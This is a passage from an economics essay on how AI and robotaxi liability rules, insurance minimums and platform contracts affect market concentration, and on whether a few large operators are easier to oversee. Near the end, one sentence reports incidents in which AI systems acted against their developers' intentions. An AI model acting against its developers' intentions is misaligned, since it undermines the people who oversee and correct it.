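So far, the platforms' contracts support only part of this prediction. The platforms sell copyright protection along with their products. But the theory also implies that customers should value a guarantee most for agents, which are the hardest to check. Google and OpenAI instead make customers responsible for what their agents do. Either demand for a guarantee is still too small or the platforms do not think they can price the risk.

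They may be right about the price, because a model platform often knows less about its customers' risks than the theory suggests. Google Cloud promises not to keep customers' prompts outside their accounts for longer than it needs to produce an answer, unless they permit it. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI limited its use of customers' content to purposes such as running the service, obeying the law and preventing abuse. These promises protect patients' privacy but make it harder to learn which customers are likely to cause claims, and the platform may never find out whether the father took the ibuprofen.

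A vendor that runs a finished booking agent for five thousand clinics would know much more than the company that built the model, because it wrote the agent's instructions and can learn of mistakes at every clinic. The vendor is therefore better placed to take on liability for a fee. It doesn't have to bear all the risk itself if an insurer will test and cover its product, as Munich Re does for the mortgage-screening tool. With such insurance, a small vendor with a good product could compete.

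Catalini and colleagues worry more about nobody taking on the liability. A firm that deploys unchecked agents keeps the savings while other people bear some of the damage, so deploying them can be profitable even when it is harmful overall. They want liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare, large losses. A platform contract that passes the risk to a software company with $500,000 in assets does not do this, because the company could not pay for a loss much larger than its assets.

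### Two routes to concentration

Platforms that take on more of the risk will probably attract customers, and copyright already gives small firms a reason to prefer a few large suppliers. Google Cloud's copyright promise applies to paid use of its own closed models, including the general availability versions of Gemini (language), Imagen (images) and Veo (video). It does not apply to models Google has released openly or to other companies' models that it hosts. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers usually has nobody else to pay copyright claims, so a small firm may choose a closed platform even if the free model is cheaper and works as well.

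A promise to pay for injuries would attract small deployers much more strongly, because a $2 million injury could ruin most of them. The clinic could keep its booking agent and stop worrying about its renewal terms. But only a few platforms could afford to make the promise, and they would attach conditions, as they do for copyright. They could require certain filters, ban medical questions or refuse whole industries. Thousands of small deployers might remain, but they would depend on the same few companies for both the AI and the money to pay for injuries.

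If platforms keep passing the risk on, small deployers will have to bear it themselves or insure against it, while insurers are gaining permission to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The software company in the example has to worry about the remaining $1.98 million, a loss that a competitor with $500 million could absorb. Customers that ask for proof of funds would then favour the competitor.

Where nobody asks for that proof, passing the risk to customers may not drive out small firms. Firms that can't pay damages can keep operating, as they did in the Texas oil fields before the bond requirement, while careful firms are more likely to leave.

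Under today's contracts, copyright protection attracts deployers to the large platforms, but liability caps leave deployers with the risk of injuries, discrimination and agents' mistakes. It is hard to tell how much either affects the choice of platform, because customers also consider the quality and price of the models. Robotaxi companies are a simpler case because their customers are passengers, who do not deploy the AI and cannot be expected to insure it.

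## What do robotaxi fleets show?

A robotaxi company pays for the crashes its cars cause, and a few large companies run most of the robotaxis in the United States. Insurance rules seem to explain little of that concentration. The insurance that states require costs very little compared with building a self-driving car, and two companies dominate even in Texas, which requires no more insurance for a robotaxi than for an ordinary car.

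### Who pays after a crash

Suppose a privately owned Tesla using Full Self-Driving hits a cyclist, who needs $300,000 of treatment. The driver still has to supervise this system, so the cyclist would normally claim against the driver, whose insurer would pay first. A minimum policy in Texas pays at most $30,000 to one injured person. The driver owes the other $270,000 and may not have it. To collect from Tesla, the cyclist would probably need to prove that the system was defective.

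Insurers still charge drivers for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving on. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla owners about 50% less per mile while the system is on, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). If Tesla paid for crashes that happened during those miles, Lemonade would have no premium to discount.

Manufacturers sometimes pay. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash on the driver and one-third on Tesla, whose Autopilot system was on at the time. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

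Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, insures its cars as a group, as a taxi firm would. "Waymo is the driver," its head of insurance, Tilia Gode, said in an interview quoted by Rogelberg (2025), in *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%*. An injured cyclist would still have to show that Waymo was at fault, but Waymo could not blame a careless human driver. It also could not pass the loss to a software supplier, because it built the driving system itself.

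Tesla now sells a supervised driving system to private owners and also runs its own driverless taxis, so who pays first after a crash depends largely on whether anyone was supposed to be watching the road.

### What American states require

Some states require operators to prove in advance that they can pay damages. Smith (2026) surveyed these rules for Connecticut's legislature in July, in *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*. Thirty-eight states set liability coverage requirements for self-driving vehicles, and 19 of those states require only the coverage an ordinary car needs. No state's minimum is above $10 million. Many states accept self-insurance, a deposit or a surety bond instead of a policy.

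An ordinary minimum for liability insurance has three parts. Texas requires 30/60/25: $30,000 for one injured person, $60,000 for everyone injured in the crash and $25,000 for property damage, or at most $85,000 in all. The table lists these minimums beside Waymo's fleet in September 2026. The city figures come from Bloomberg, as reported in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

| State | Minimum cover for one robotaxi crash | Waymo cars |
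|---|---|---|
| California | $5 million | More than 2,100 |
| Arizona | $65,000 | More than 500 |
| Texas | $85,000 | More than 450 |
| Florida | $1 million | More than 250 |
| Georgia | $350,000 | More than 200 |
| Tennessee | $75,000 | More than 100 |
| Colorado | $65,000 | Dozens |

More than half of Waymo's cars are in the state with the highest minimum, $5 million. That requirement evidently has not deterred Waymo, though it might deter a small company.

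States often require more insurance coverage from a company that is testing than from one that carries passengers. Nevada requires $5 million from testers and $1.5 million from robotaxi networks. New Hampshire requires $5 million for testing and only the ordinary minimum after that. Massachusetts requires testers to carry a $10 million umbrella policy on top of their other coverage. Every new operator starts by testing, so the largest requirements apply when a firm has the fewest cars and no fare revenue.

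Legislatures also disagree about whether businesses should carry more insurance than private owners. Alabama requires $100,000 for a private driverless car and $1 million for one that a company operates. Kentucky requires $1 million for a personal vehicle but accepts less from a small commercial carrier: $100,000 per person and $300,000 per accident for injuries, and $50,000 for property damage.

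### Five cars and five thousand

The cost of a $5 million requirement depends on whether the law applies it to the firm or to each vehicle. California's vehicle code applies it to the manufacturer, and Vermont and Maryland apply it to the tester, so one sum can cover a whole fleet. Maine requires $5 million per occurrence, and New York requires it per vehicle.

Rogelberg reports that Goldman Sachs estimated the insurance cost of a self-driving car at about $0.50 a mile in 2025. The table gives the yearly cost per car, assuming that a firm forgoes a 5% annual return on money it sets aside and that each car drives 50,000 miles a year.

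| How the firm meets the rule | 5 cars | 5,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sets aside $5 million for the whole firm | $50,000 | $50 |
| Sets aside $5 million for every car | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Buys insurance at $0.50 a mile | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Under the firm-wide rule, both companies give up $250,000 a year, but the larger one spreads it over a thousand times as many cars. In October 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week with about 1,500 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal (2025), or roughly 8,700 trips per car per year. At that rate, the rule would add about $5.75 to each of the small firm's fares and less than a cent to each of the large firm's. Both firms would also have to pay their claims, which the first two rows of the table leave out.

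Requiring companies to hold $5 million in cash for every car would remove the advantage of size, but a fleet of 5,000 would then need to hold $25 billion. New York's requirement works only because an insurer can promise $5 million on each of many cars without holding that much for each.

The small firm would therefore buy a policy too. If the insurer charged both firms the same rate per mile, size would make no difference. But the insurer would probably want to examine the driving system first. As with the clinic's booking agent, that check would cost the small firm far more per car. A small firm that used a system the insurer already knew could avoid much of this cost.

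These gaps are large enough to matter to a five-car firm, much as the Texas bond mattered to the smallest oil producers. But an oil producer could start with one old well, and nobody can start a robotaxi business that cheaply.

### Who runs the fleets

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities in October 2026. It reportedly plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, 2026). It has also announced plans for London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada.

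Texas publishes the best figures on Waymo's rivals because a new law required operators to register their fleets from May 2026. That month the state listed 577 driverless vehicles for Waymo, 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Amazon's Zoox, the news site Parameter reported. Waymo had 57% of these five companies' vehicles.

By mid-November Tesla had 1,507 robotaxis registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese report on the state's register. Tesla had added 200 Cybercabs, its two-seat cars built for driverless service, in a single day. But a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) found that riders had spotted only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by the end of the month.

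Tesla's registered fleet grew about 36-fold in six months. An operator's lead can disappear quickly when the challenger already has car factories and a large balance sheet. A small firm with equally good software could not have built those cars.

The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page lists Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as deployed, with subsidiaries of Volkswagen and Hyundai at earlier stages. Avride, which was testing there, belongs to the technology company Nebius. All six are large companies or are owned by one.

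### Why there are so few operators

The most obvious reason is the cost of developing the technology. Waymo had raised $11 billion by late 2024, according to Rogelberg, and has since added $16 billion in equity and a $5 billion loan. At the same 5%, that $32 billion costs $1.6 billion a year, or $400,000 for each of Waymo's 4,000 cars. Meeting a $5 million requirement costs $250,000 a year, or about $63 per car. Part of the $32 billion pays for cars and expanding to new cities rather than development, but the difference is still very large.

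General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding it in December 2024. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the street. She reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million, about a thousandth of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. The accident also led California to suspend Cruise's permits, which damaged the business far more than the settlement did.

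Mapping adds a cost in every city. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) says that employees in Munich will first drive the cars by hand and map the streets in detail, and then trained specialists will test the system from behind the wheel. Waymo announced the plan in August 2026 and aims to carry the public towards the end of 2027, so it will pay for more than a year of work before it collects a fare. The map costs about the same whether 5 cars or 500 later use it.

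Remote support has a similar effect. Waymo needs staff who can help its cars remotely (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Suppose one person can support 40 cars. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time employees. If each costs $80,000 a year, a firm with 5 cars pays about $67,000 per car and a firm with 5,000 pays about $8,400. The small firm would spend more on remote support than on setting aside $5 million.

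Losing a permit can close a business, as Cruise found, but permit requirements do not seem to keep many companies from starting. Texas now requires commercial driverless vehicles to have state authorisation, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or revoke, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that 16 companies had filed plans telling police and firefighters how to deal with their vehicles before that requirement took effect. Several of them run trucks rather than taxis, and few have put hundreds of cars on the road.

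None of these costs explains why companies own driverless cars instead of selling them to the public. Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won't Drive Itself* gives a technical reason: a fleet can stay in areas with predictable conditions, while a private car has to cope with any conditions anywhere. Most of the 43 experts interviewed for RAND's *Autonomous Vehicles and the Future of Auto Insurance* (Stanley, Grisé and Anderson, 2020) had already expected fleet ownership.

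Texas's low minimum sets how much insurance a firm must carry but doesn't cap what a court can award, so it doesn't prove that liability is unimportant. A five-car operator with an $85,000 policy could lose everything after one serious crash. An investor might refuse to back it for that reason, and a firm that never started wouldn't appear in any records.

### The claims data insurers want

Insurers have much more data on robotaxis than on booking agents, but still not enough to price them as confidently as human drivers. When it began working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo (2022) said that past collisions were too sparse for the usual actuarial methods. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) then compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Injury claims were 92% lower and property damage claims 88% lower. The study relied on Waymo's own operations,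 and Waymo commissioned it.

Those miles produced only eleven claims, nine for property damage and two for injuries. At that rate, a fleet would need about 2.5 billion miles to produce the 1,082 claims that actuaries treat as fully credible. Waymo was more than 200 million miles ahead of Tesla by September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, but that distance would produce about 90 claims. A fleet of 20,000 cars could reach 1,082 claims in two and a half years. A firm with 5 equally safe cars would average one claim every nine years, so its own record could never earn it a lower insurance price.

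*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, considers Waymo's crash data promising but narrow. Before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones, NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, wants credible data on how often automated cars crash, how severe the damage is, how much it costs to repair, and what caused it. Lemonade already prices automated miles differently, although its discount applies to cars with a supervising driver.

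Shared data would help small operators most. Stanley and colleagues urged manufacturers and insurers to develop a way of sharing it. Trüstedt goes further in *Liability and Safety*, proposing a Europe-wide database of every accident in autonomous mode, run jointly by manufacturers, regulators and insurers. Trüstedt is an executive at the insurer Allianz, which would gain from such a database, but so would any insurer that wanted to cover a newcomer.

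### Britain and Germany

Before a type of self-driving vehicle is authorised for Britain's roads, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, such as the carmaker or software developer, to take responsibility for how those vehicles drive. That company must be of good repute and good financial standing, but the act sets no specific financial threshold. While the system is driving, the law protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences. A service without a person in that role needs a licensed operator.

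Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Fortune (2025) reported that officials were still working out the permit rules in October 2025 and planned to allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026. The government has aimed to bring the whole of the newer act into force in the second half of 2027.

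Germany makes the vehicle's owner strictly liable, whether a person or an automated system was driving, and requires the owner to have insurance. The victim has to prove only that the vehicle's operation caused the damage. Trüstedt notes that German legislators kept these rules when they revised the law for automated driving in 2017 and 2021. Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability* argues for the same order of payment, in which the insurer compensates the victim first and settles the manufacturer's share later.

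Car ownership in Germany is strong evidence that strict liability does not by itself concentrate an activity. Tens of millions of Germans own cars under strict liability because they can buy the compulsory insurance at a predictable price, which insurers set using a huge pool of past claims. Insurers do not yet have a comparable pool for driverless cars.

Waymo has chosen to enter Europe with an insurer, Allianz Partners. Browning (2026) reports in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* that their agreement includes motor fleet insurance, general and product liability cover, claims handling and safety research. It starts with Germany, and PYMNTS reports that the cover will also extend to London. Waymo, valued at $126 billion, could pay for most crashes itself, but an insurer is still useful for compulsory cover and local claims expertise. Allianz may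 also learn enough from Waymo's crashes to price insurance for the next operator.

### Buying the driving system

A firm that buys its driving system avoids most of the development cost. Uber plans to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid cars with software from the start-up Nuro, and *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) reports that Houston should get them by mid-2027. That spreads the work among three companies, but Uber is still a large operator. The British developer Wayve is betting that licensing its system will be a bigger business than running taxis, according to The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's German Expansion Started Months Before Anyone Noticed* (2026).

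The Croatian start-up Verne may be the best example of a smaller operator. It began driverless passenger rides in Zagreb in September 2026, using a driving system from Pony.ai of China. Verne's contract with Pony.ai matters as much as its insurance. If the software causes a crash and the contract caps Pony.ai's liability at a year of fees, Verne would be in much the same position as the clinic with its booking agent.

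Some carmakers have instead offered to accept liability for cars their customers own. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would pay whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode, but Volvo has yet to sell a car that needs no supervision. Mercedes-Benz has said it accepts responsibility while its Drive Pilot system is driving, but the system works only on certain motorways and at limited speeds. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for damage that its automated parking causes in China.

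These promises cover narrow tasks whose risk the manufacturer can estimate fairly well. If a carmaker made the same promise for whole journeys, a household could run one driverless car without taking on more liability than a fleet operator does. Driverless cars could then have millions of owners, although only manufacturers with enough money to keep the promise could make it.

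## How much of the concentration comes from liability, and what does it cost competition?

Liability probably explains little of the concentration in building or hosting AI models. A few companies lead those markets mainly because models and data centres are expensive. Liability's effect on deployment is harder to judge because nobody publishes market shares for deployers. The closest measured case is Europe's privacy law, which pushed websites towards a few big suppliers within days, though most of the effect had faded by the end of the year.

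### Three markets

Building models is the most concentrated market. When businesses connect their own software to an AI model, 55% of their spending goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google, according to *2026* (2026), a yearly report on business spending by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three shares alone give 55² + 31² + 9², or 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier, when the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, a market above 2,500 was highly concentrated.

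Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, published an earlier survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, in which OpenAI had about 56% of large businesses' spending. The two surveys differ on which company leads, but in both, one company receives more than half the spending.

Hosting is less concentrated. Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Their combined 61% is the same as in 2023 and slightly below the 63% that *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025) reports for 2025. Newer suppliers such as SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2% or 3% each, although Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make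 a profit and some to merge. These figures cover all cloud computing, so shares of AI hosting could be quite different.

The deployment figures cover which firms use AI but not their market shares. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

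Spending is much more uneven. In July 2026, the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI, more than 600 times what the typical business spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). That puts the typical business at about $12 per employee. But a start-up with ten engineers could easily be in the top 1%, so this doesn't show that large firms run most AI systems. The Texas robotaxi register is a rare record of how many systems each operator has.

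If liability were the main cause of concentration, spending on AI applications should be most concentrated where AI can injure people or discriminate against them. Coding agents rarely do either, yet yearly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and the two now have 70% of the coding market. Menlo Ventures estimates that established software companies have 68% of the market in human resources, where vendors face lawsuits like the one against Workday, but 91% in IT and 88% in data science, where such lawsuits are less likely. These markets differ in many other ways, so the test is weak, but it doesn't support the liability explanation.

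### The case that the law favours large firms

The argument that law favours large firms is strongest when a law requires work before anyone has been hurt. Daniel Lyons (2025) makes this argument against Colorado's 2024 AI Act in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The act required firms that used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take several steps against discrimination. Even a firm that took them all, and paid for the tests and audits, would earn only a presumption that it had been careful, which a plaintiff could rebut, so it could still lose a lawsuit.

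Lyons argues that large companies can afford the testing, lawyers and insurance, while start-ups, charities and smaller firms generally cannot. The law would then concentrate both the development of AI and its use.

The earlier arithmetic supports this. The firm with 10 systems had fixed costs five times its expected damages, and insurance doesn't pay for audits. A small firm might save money by buying from a large vendor that has already done the audit, in which case the law would increase concentration among suppliers too.

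Lyons gives no figures, and Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody could measure its effects. Lyons would keep ordinary negligence and discrimination law because that law treats AI like any other tool. But a clinic sued for negligence over its agent's advice would still have to hire lawyers and an expert, so part of the disadvantage would remain. Lyons's argument is therefore stronger against compulsory audits than against liability itself.

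### Why AI might concentrate anyway

Large companies would have an advantage in building models under any liability rule. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $0.10 to run per million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has to charge $1.10 per million to break even. A developer that sells ten times as many can break even at $0.20.

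Menlo Ventures estimates that the industry now spends $102.5 billion a year developing models, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on its survey. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals about 1.5% of that.

The timing also suggests that liability was not the main cause. The three leading developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in the year to September 2026, before the EU's new product liability rules or Colorado's replacement law applied. Some businesses may have reacted early, as some Texas oil producers seem to have done, but the quality of the models probably explains much more of such a fast rise.

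Deployers may concentrate for a different reason. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how large a firm should be when its workers can be people or AI agents. Liability plays no part in the model. In their worked example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is:

L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c × 1/(1 + m)

L is the workers' skill, φ is the gain from dividing up the work, set at 1.75, and c is how well the workers coordinate. The last term is the output lost as workers split their attention among more colleagues. Output per worker is highest at a firm size of m = φ/(1 − c) − 1. For human specialists, with c at 0.75, the best size is 6. If c rises to 0.97, the best size is about 57, and if c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker.

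L doesn't appear in the formula for the best size, so more skilful AI does not by itself make large firms better. Imas and colleagues think it could shrink firms at first, because a manager could do more with a few agents. Agents that coordinate well would make firms larger. Today's agents coordinate poorly, and Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. But if c passed 1, one company could take over the market for booking agents even if no patient could sue it.

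Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, accepts that liability makes it harder to enter the market but notes that scholars expect AI to produce natural monopolies anyway, meaning markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. On this view, making developers liable would reduce competition only slightly, because there would be little competition even without liability.

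This reasoning does not apply to deployers. A clinic doesn't have to train a model, and thousands of clinics can each run an agent at about the same cost. Liability could therefore do the most damage to competition in deployment, the market for which the fewest figures are available.

### What Europe's privacy law did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what businesses may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is larger. A website could be held liable for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, much as a clinic can be held liable for what its AI agent does.

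Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites responded. Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor directly, so researchers can see which vendors a site uses. Johnson and colleagues repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France.

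A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their links to vendors by 15%. About three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. The concentration index rose from 146 to 171 (17%) for all vendors and from 348 to 436 (25%) for advertising vendors. Both indexes are low partly because a website can use many vendors at once, so their increases are more informative than their levels.

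Google and Facebook account for the whole rise in concentration. Without them, the concentration index fell slightly, from 46 to 43. When a website had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and dropped only one, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

The index seems to have risen because websites chose larger vendors, not because of visitors' consent choices, since it rose by about 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product or may comply better with the law, which reduces its customers' legal risk. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

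By the end of 2018 the overall index was back to 146, although the advertising index was still 6.3% higher than before the law. That return doesn't prove the effect was temporary, because regulators issued few fines that year and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They also found that concentration rose and that websites, even those with no European audience, cut their links to vendors.

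The law affected apps more severely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. Of 650 German developers who answered a survey, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app and decided not to launch it.

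The app figures don't measure market share. Janßen and colleagues expect a law like this to remove mainly apps with few users, so the exits may have barely changed which companies served most people, as in the Texas oil fields.

### Compliance duties and liability

The GDPR raised compliance costs and legal risk together, so these studies cannot show how much concentration came from each. The difference matters for AI because a compliance duty costs money whether or not anyone is harmed, while most of the cost of liability depends on how much harm a firm does. Compliance also often costs a small firm about as much as a large one, whereas insurance can spread the cost of liability. A legislature can excuse small firms from an audit without directly hurting anyone, but excusing them from liability would leave the father in the ibuprofen case to pay his own hospital bill.

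Websites could relax their GDPR compliance when regulators were slow to issue fines, but an injured patient can sue even if no regulator acts. Liability also has no single deadline by which thousands of businesses review their suppliers. The GDPR studies therefore probably overstate how quickly liability would concentrate AI deployment, but may understate how long the effect would last.

The websites' choice of vendor is probably the closest parallel. A clinic that fears a lawsuit may pick the best-known AI platform, as websites kept Google, even though the platform's contract would probably limit what the clinic could recover to a year of fees.

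### Cheaper models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, counteract concentration. The best ones are only a few months behind the best closed models. According to 岳, their average price fell by about two-thirds in a year, to $0.13 per million tokens, while closed models cost about $0.70. Open models' share of usage by American businesses rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because they were so cheap.

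A clinic whose agent uses 100 million tokens a year would pay $70 for a closed model and $13 for an open one, and probably wouldn't notice the difference. A vendor serving 5,000 such clinics would save $285,000 a year, and one serving 50 would save $2,850. Because the saving is proportional to use, it doesn't favour the larger vendor as the cost of an audit does. A small vendor could also switch to an open model if a closed platform raised its prices.

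The market for open models is also concentrated. American businesses spend 89% of their open-model budgets on Chinese companies' models, including 61% on Moonshot's Kimi alone. The shares 岳 lists give a concentration index of about 4,100, roughly the same as for models as a whole. But once Moonshot publishes a model, other companies can host it, so a high share gives Moonshot much less power over the price.

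### Losing a supplier who might pay

A vendor that runs an open model itself usually has no supplier to share a loss with. For injuries, this may not cost it much. The vendor with 5,000 clinics would pay a closed platform $350,000 a year, so under a twelve-month cap it could recover at most that amount, and only if the platform was at fault. Switching to the open model would save it $285,000 a year. At the 34% loading that small employers pay for health insurance, those savings would buy cover for about $213,000 of expected losses a year, or roughly two claims the size of the father's.

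The vendor also gives up the platforms' copyright promise, but a booking agent that writes short messages about appointments has little need of it.

Injured people may lose more than the vendor does. The father could try to sue a closed platform directly. If the model is open, its developer may be in another country and have no contract with anyone involved. The EU's revised product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the product's defects. With an open model, the father's best defendants would be the vendor and the clinic, so he would depend on their having money or insurance.

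### Prices, entry and contract terms

Economists expect prices to rise when there are fewer competitors. In Cournot's model of competition, where each company decides how much to sell, the average profit margin as a share of price equals the index divided by 10,000, then divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, the rise in the index from 2,770 to 4,067 would raise the margin from about 14% to 20%, and prices by about 8% if costs stayed the same.

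The price of open models fell by two-thirds in a year, so an 8% markup might only make prices fall a little less than they otherwise would. For the clinic, 8% of a $70 bill is less than $6. The clinic is more exposed to concentration among vendors of finished booking agents, for which there are no reliable market share figures.

The loss of new products could do much more harm. Suppose one new AI agent in a hundred turns out to be excellent, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A rule that halves the number of new agents would also halve the number of excellent ones. Something close to this happened with apps under the EU's data protection law. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long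 run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about 32%. That estimate comes from a model, and they had no unaffected group of apps to compare with.

Everyone knew which Texas oil wells were nearly dry, so the state lost little oil when their owners left. A new AI product is more like a new app, whose value is hard to know in advance.

Fewer suppliers should also mean worse contract terms, but the evidence is mixed. The platforms' twelve-month caps were common in cloud contracts long before the AI boom. The platforms also make similar copyright promises, which suggests that a few large rivals can still compete on terms.

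Moving to another platform may become harder as businesses hand over more of the work. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of 169 organisations with at least 100 employees. A quarter expected a model company to run the system that controls their agents by the end of 2026. As their main concern with this arrangement, 28% named inflexibility across models and tools and 16% named lock-in. The most popular platform has changed in almost every round of the survey, which could mean that businesses still switch, but the sample has changed too. If switching does become harder, large customers will be less able to negotiate a higher liability cap by threatening to leave. A clinic probably couldn't negotiate one this way even with many platforms to choose from.

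### When concentration is worth accepting

Concentration can be worth the loss of competition if the firms that leave were causing more harm than the firms that replace them. In the earlier example, a $400 precaution prevented $3,000 of expected damage a year, so society gains $2,600 for every system that moves from a judgment-proof firm to a careful operator.

Suppose 10,000 systems move to a careful large operator, which then uses its market power to add $500 to the yearly price. As a result, 1,000 customers stop using AI. On average, they valued the system at about $250 more than the competitive price, so together they lose $250,000. The other 9,000 systems bring a gain of $23.4 million.

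If the firms that left were already careful, there is no gain to offset the $250,000, and the remaining customers pay the large operator an extra $4.5 million a year. The calculation also leaves out the products nobody builds, which the app study suggests could be the largest loss.

The answer therefore depends mostly on which firms leave. In Texas, the small drillers with the worst environmental records left, and pollution fell. After the GDPR, apps became less intrusive, but Janßen and colleagues found that this partly continued an earlier trend. Researchers can't tell which pattern AI follows without knowing which deployers gave up their systems and how much harm each was causing, and no public record contains that information.

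## Are a few large operators easier to oversee?

Regulators can find, inspect and stop a few large AI companies more easily than thousands of small ones. They may not understand the large ones any better, because most of the evidence about a company's AI comes from the company itself. Large companies also have more influence over the rules, and stopping their systems disrupts more people.

### Reaching every operator

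Suppose a health regulator has 20 inspectors who each work 1,600 hours a year, and checking how a clinic set up its booking agent takes 200 hours. The regulator can make 160 checks a year. If 5,000 clinics each run their own agent, a clinic can expect a check about once every 31 years. If one company runs the agents for all 5,000, the regulator can spend ten times as long checking that company's system every year and use only about 6% of its inspectors' time.

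When inspections are rare, fines must be large to work. If a clinic saves $5,000 by not testing its agent and has a 3.2% chance of being inspected that year, the fine would have to be more than $156,000 to make testing the cheaper choice. Many clinics couldn't pay that. For a company that expects an inspection every year, the fine only has to be larger than what it saves by not testing, and the company could probably pay it.

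Large operators also have a reputation to protect, as Cruise found after one accident. The owner of a thinly funded start-up can close it and open another under a new name.

Companies sometimes hold back without being ordered to, perhaps partly because they fear bad publicity. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. Cotra, who works at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, thinks the industry will probably need technical standards that apply to every company. Five companies could probably agree on such standards sooner than five hundred could.

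### Withdrawing two models in an evening

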